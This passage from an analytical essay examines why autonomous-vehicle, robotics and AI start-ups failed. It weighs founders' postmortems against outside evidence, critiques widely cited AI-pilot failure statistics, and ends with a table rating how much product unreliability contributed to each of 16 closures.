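Postmortems also leave out companies that had the same faults and survived. A finding that 80% of closed robot companies missed their deadlines would help explain the closures only if fewer than 80% of the surviving companies missed theirs.

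If Waymo had failed, at least one of its faults would have made a convincing postmortem. Boris Sofman, who led its trucking work, said in 8VC's *Boris Sofman (Bedrock Robotics) & Malhar Patel (Applied Intuition) Fireside Chat* that Waymo's first driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs was safer than human drivers but relied heavily on rules that engineers had written by hand. He called the system "brittle" and said that fixing one problem often caused another. In 2019 or 2020 Waymo switched to software that learned how to behave from data, particularly from human drivers, and expansion became much easier.

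If Alphabet had stopped funding Waymo in 2019, Waymo's managers could truthfully have blamed a brittle system that they couldn't expand. But readers of that explanation might have concluded that nobody could fix the system.

### What the writer may want

When Seltz-Axmacher published his explanation, he was trying to sell Starsky's patents on operating unmanned vehicles. He wrote that the company's approach was right and its timing wrong, which is what a seller would want a buyer to believe. He also told Heavy Duty Trucking that Starsky would have needed another couple of years to run unmanned every day. That statement deserves more weight because it made the technology look less finished.

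Seltz-Axmacher later founded Polymath Robotics, which he told the Audrow Nash Podcast makes it easy to add autonomy to off-highway vehicles. That business fits his 2020 argument that driverless vehicles were achievable in limited uses, but he made the argument before he had the product to sell, and building a company on it suggests that he believed it. In Ride AI's *Lessons from V1 AV (with Stefan Seltz-Axmacher)*, he particularly stressed overconfidence in machine learning and the belief that one solution would work everywhere.

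Seltz-Axmacher also complained that investors "expect founders to lie to them", according to SlashGear. He asked how they could believe that the Florida run had carried only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. Investors couldn't have checked that figure. At the American road death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a 9.4-mile drive carries a risk of about one in ten million, so even the risk Starsky claimed was about ten times as high. That may be acceptable for a single test, but a fleet with the same risk would have a fatal accident every 9.4 million miles on average. An investor could have believed Seltz-Axmacher and still concluded that the truck wasn't ready for service.

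Xu first published the K-Scale postmortem on LinkedIn, where employers look for staff. Xu has worked mostly in hardware and argues that K-Scale's hardware builders had too little say and received too little credit. The most enthusiastic comment under the article came from someone who has manufactured actuators for 25 years. K-Scale's own launch pitch supports part of Xu's account, but an engineer who worked on the walking software might have described the same months differently.

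People at surviving companies have interests too. Sofman now runs Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines, and says that public roads are a very difficult place for a start-up to begin. Malhar Patel works for Applied Intuition, which sells software to vehicle manufacturers, and says that self-driving companies usually failed when they competed with those manufacturers. Both men recommend roughly what their own companies do. Still, Patel's estimate that a self-driving programme costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year is consistent with what GM expected to save by leaving the robotaxi business.

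### Starsky's forecast after six years

In March 2020, Seltz-Axmacher wrote that "no one should be betting a business on safe AI decision makers". He also thought human-equivalent driving would probably go no further than Level 3.

This soon proved wrong as a forecast about technology. He described a consensus that self-driving cars were at least ten years away, but Waymo opened its driverless service to the public later that year. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone. Hubbard reports 6.0 collisions per million miles for that quarter, counting even minor contact. That was the lowest rate in seven quarters of comparable data.

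Seltz-Axmacher's main technical argument was that supervised machine learning had disappointed because rare situations became harder to find as models improved. According to Sofman, Waymo was turning to learned driving behaviour at almost the same time. Waymo also found a way to produce rare situations in simulation, where it discovered about 99% of its bugs. Many of the simulated scenarios altered recordings of real drives by changing a vehicle's path or adding a pedestrian.

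Sofman's experience supports Seltz-Axmacher's point about cost, though. Sofman said that once a car's remaining faults appear only about once in a million miles, fixing one can create half a dozen others. Hundreds of engineers can then work for a long time without making the car safer overall, and it becomes harder to measure an improvement than to make one.

Seltz-Axmacher also expected self-driving companies to lose momentum for two years and then attract almost no investment for several more years. Instead, Embark went public in 2021, and GM kept funding Cruise until December 2024. He apparently expected no other unmanned highway test for five years, but TuSimple ran one 21 months later.

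His advice to businesses has held up better than his forecast. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, counts Locomation among the failed truck companies, alongside Starsky, Embark and TuSimple. Waymo and Uber abandoned their truck programmes. Sofman says Waymo's move from cars to trucks had become much easier by then, so Waymo may not have stopped because of technical difficulty. Malhar Patel says most self-driving companies founded in 2015 or 2016 no longer exist. A start-up without a rich owner would usually have done well to follow the advice.

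Aurora is the main exception among truck companies. It had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton, and a large freight carrier, Hirschbach, had agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with its system. In February, Aurora told shareholders that its system could drive without a human driver in rain, fog and heavy wind, and had caused no collisions in driverless service. Even if that record held for all 440,000 miles, the true rate could be as high as one collision every 147,000 miles under the 3/*n* rule. Aurora also decides which collisions to attribute to its system.

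Many of those miles still had an observer in the cab, at the request of Aurora's manufacturing partner. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) described trucks that could run without one as still to come. By July, Aurora (2026) had launched those trucks and planned to put hundreds on the road during the year. The company also faces obstacles unrelated to its software. In August, California issued its first permits for testing autonomous trucks to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

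Seltz-Axmacher was most clearly right about limited uses. Kodiak turned from interstate highways to hauling sand for oil and gas wells in constrained areas. Paxton calls this a good business, with about 35 trucks in 2025. A truck can stop safely more easily on a private site than on a highway, and the company can expand before its trucks can handle every public road.

### What the failure statistics count

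Single cases can mislead, so many commentators turn to aggregate figures. The most famous, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops technical standards for AI agents.

Estrada (2025) wrote in Fortune that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, and that the research included 150 interviews. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) says MIT NANDA's report refers to 52 interviews and gives little information about who took part. Raynovich quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who traced the 5% to custom AI tools that companies had "successfully implemented", with success defined as a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. By that definition, a tool could work correctly every time and still count as a failure because few employees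 used it.

The report's chart is also ambiguous. It shows 20% of companies piloting such tools and 5% implementing them successfully. If both percentages refer to the same group of companies, a quarter of the pilots succeeded. The failure rate is 95% only if the 5% is a share of pilots, and Raynovich complains that the report leaves this unclear. Companies had much more success with general-purpose language models, which 80% investigated and 40% implemented successfully.

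According to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025), investors nevertheless treated the report as a verdict on AI as a whole, which went beyond its findings. Raynovich's counterevidence, a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects, is weak too. Raynovich acknowledges that the firm behind the database, Raynovich's own, chose the projects because they had reported benefits, so the database can show that some projects succeed but not how many fail.

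In a 2025 S&P Global survey of more than 1,000 companies in North America and Europe, 42% said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. People often misquote this figure as the share of initiatives that companies abandoned. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles. A manager might also drop a reliable system because a cheaper one had appeared, and a company that runs ten inexpensive trials to find one useful product would count as having abandoned most of its initiatives.

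Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted in June 2025 that rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls would lead companies to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Unreliable agents could contribute to all three problems, but the forecast doesn't separate unreliability from other causes. Its deadline hasn't arrived. Gartner published it with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll measured their organisations' investment in AI agents, not cancellations.

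A closure rate for AI start-ups is even harder to calculate. Surveys such as InternetUA's list notable failures but do not count the companies that were operating at the start of the period. Anyone compiling a full count for 2026 would also have to decide whether to include sales and changes of product. For example, Adept's chief executive and several colleagues moved to Amazon, and the company Anything is closing its app builder but says it is going in a new direction.

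### Stated causes and other evidence

The table sorts 16 of the companies by how much unreliability contributed to their closure, sale or change of course. Unreliability counts as the main cause if outside evidence shows that the product often failed at its basic job and that customers rejected it. It counts as contributing if outsiders or insiders described technical failures or limits that plausibly led the company to lose money, customers or permission to operate, but other causes mattered at least as much. "Not shown" means the evidence is missing or too weak, so the product may still have been unreliable.

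The table leaves out Nate, Nikola and Builder.ai, because the main dispute about them is whether they misled investors.

| Company | Founder's or owner's account | What other evidence adds | Role of unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky | Bad timing, as investors left the field | One unmanned run on a public highway; no outside count of interventions | Contributing |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Presented its sale as a partnership with Aurora | Federal investigators found software and safety failures | Contributing |
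| Argo AI | Profitable autonomy at scale was too far off | No public data on how often its cars needed help | Not shown |
| Cruise | Cost of reaching scale; competition | The dragging, the lost permit and a false report | Contributing |
| Ghost Autonomy | Funding climate; uncertain path to profit | No published failure rate | Not shown |
| K-Scale | Too little capital; high cost per robot | Its operations chief described months of trouble with walking | Contributing |
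| Vicarious Surgical | Almost out of cash | An unfinished design; one successful day on a synthetic abdomen | Not shown |
| Everyday Robots | Alphabet was cutting costs | Its leader thought learning would require thousands of robots | Contributing |
| Rethink Robotics | Low sales; a buyer withdrew | Its first robot was too imprecise for many factory jobs | Contributing |
| Humane | Announced a sale of assets to HP | Frequent failures in a review; more returns than sales one summer | Main |
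| Adept | Raising money for models would distract from its agent | No published failure rate | Not shown |
| Relay | Its founder took a job at Google | Larger rivals built similar features; revenue was modest | Not shown |
| Ollie | Growth was too slow to raise more money | No outside test | Not shown |
| Anything | A "new direction" | One customer reported missing text and a 24-hour outage | Not shown |
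| Murmur Labs | Too few buyers; a feature that didn't work well enough | OpenAI later launched a similar tool | Contributing |
| Olympia | Competition from large AI companies | The founders also had a dispute; no published failure rate | Not shown |

Several entries are arguable. Humane could move to "contributing", because Rabbit kept going after similar reviews with a cheaper device and no subscription. Cruise could move the other way if the pedestrian-dragging accident and the lost permit made its costs unacceptable to GM, though GM might have stopped accepting them anyway. K-Scale was also late in getting its robot to walk properly, and investors were funding other humanoid companies at the time, so a working robot might have saved it.

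Everyday Robots counts as a reliability failure only if needing far more training data is a reliability problem. Rethink counts only if imprecision is treated as unreliability, even though its first robot could do what the company demonstrated. The case for including Starsky rests largely on the founder's own estimate of the remaining work. It is reasonable to suspect that unreliable systems made investing in Argo and Adept less attractive, but neither the companies' owners nor outsiders published failure rates that would confirm it.
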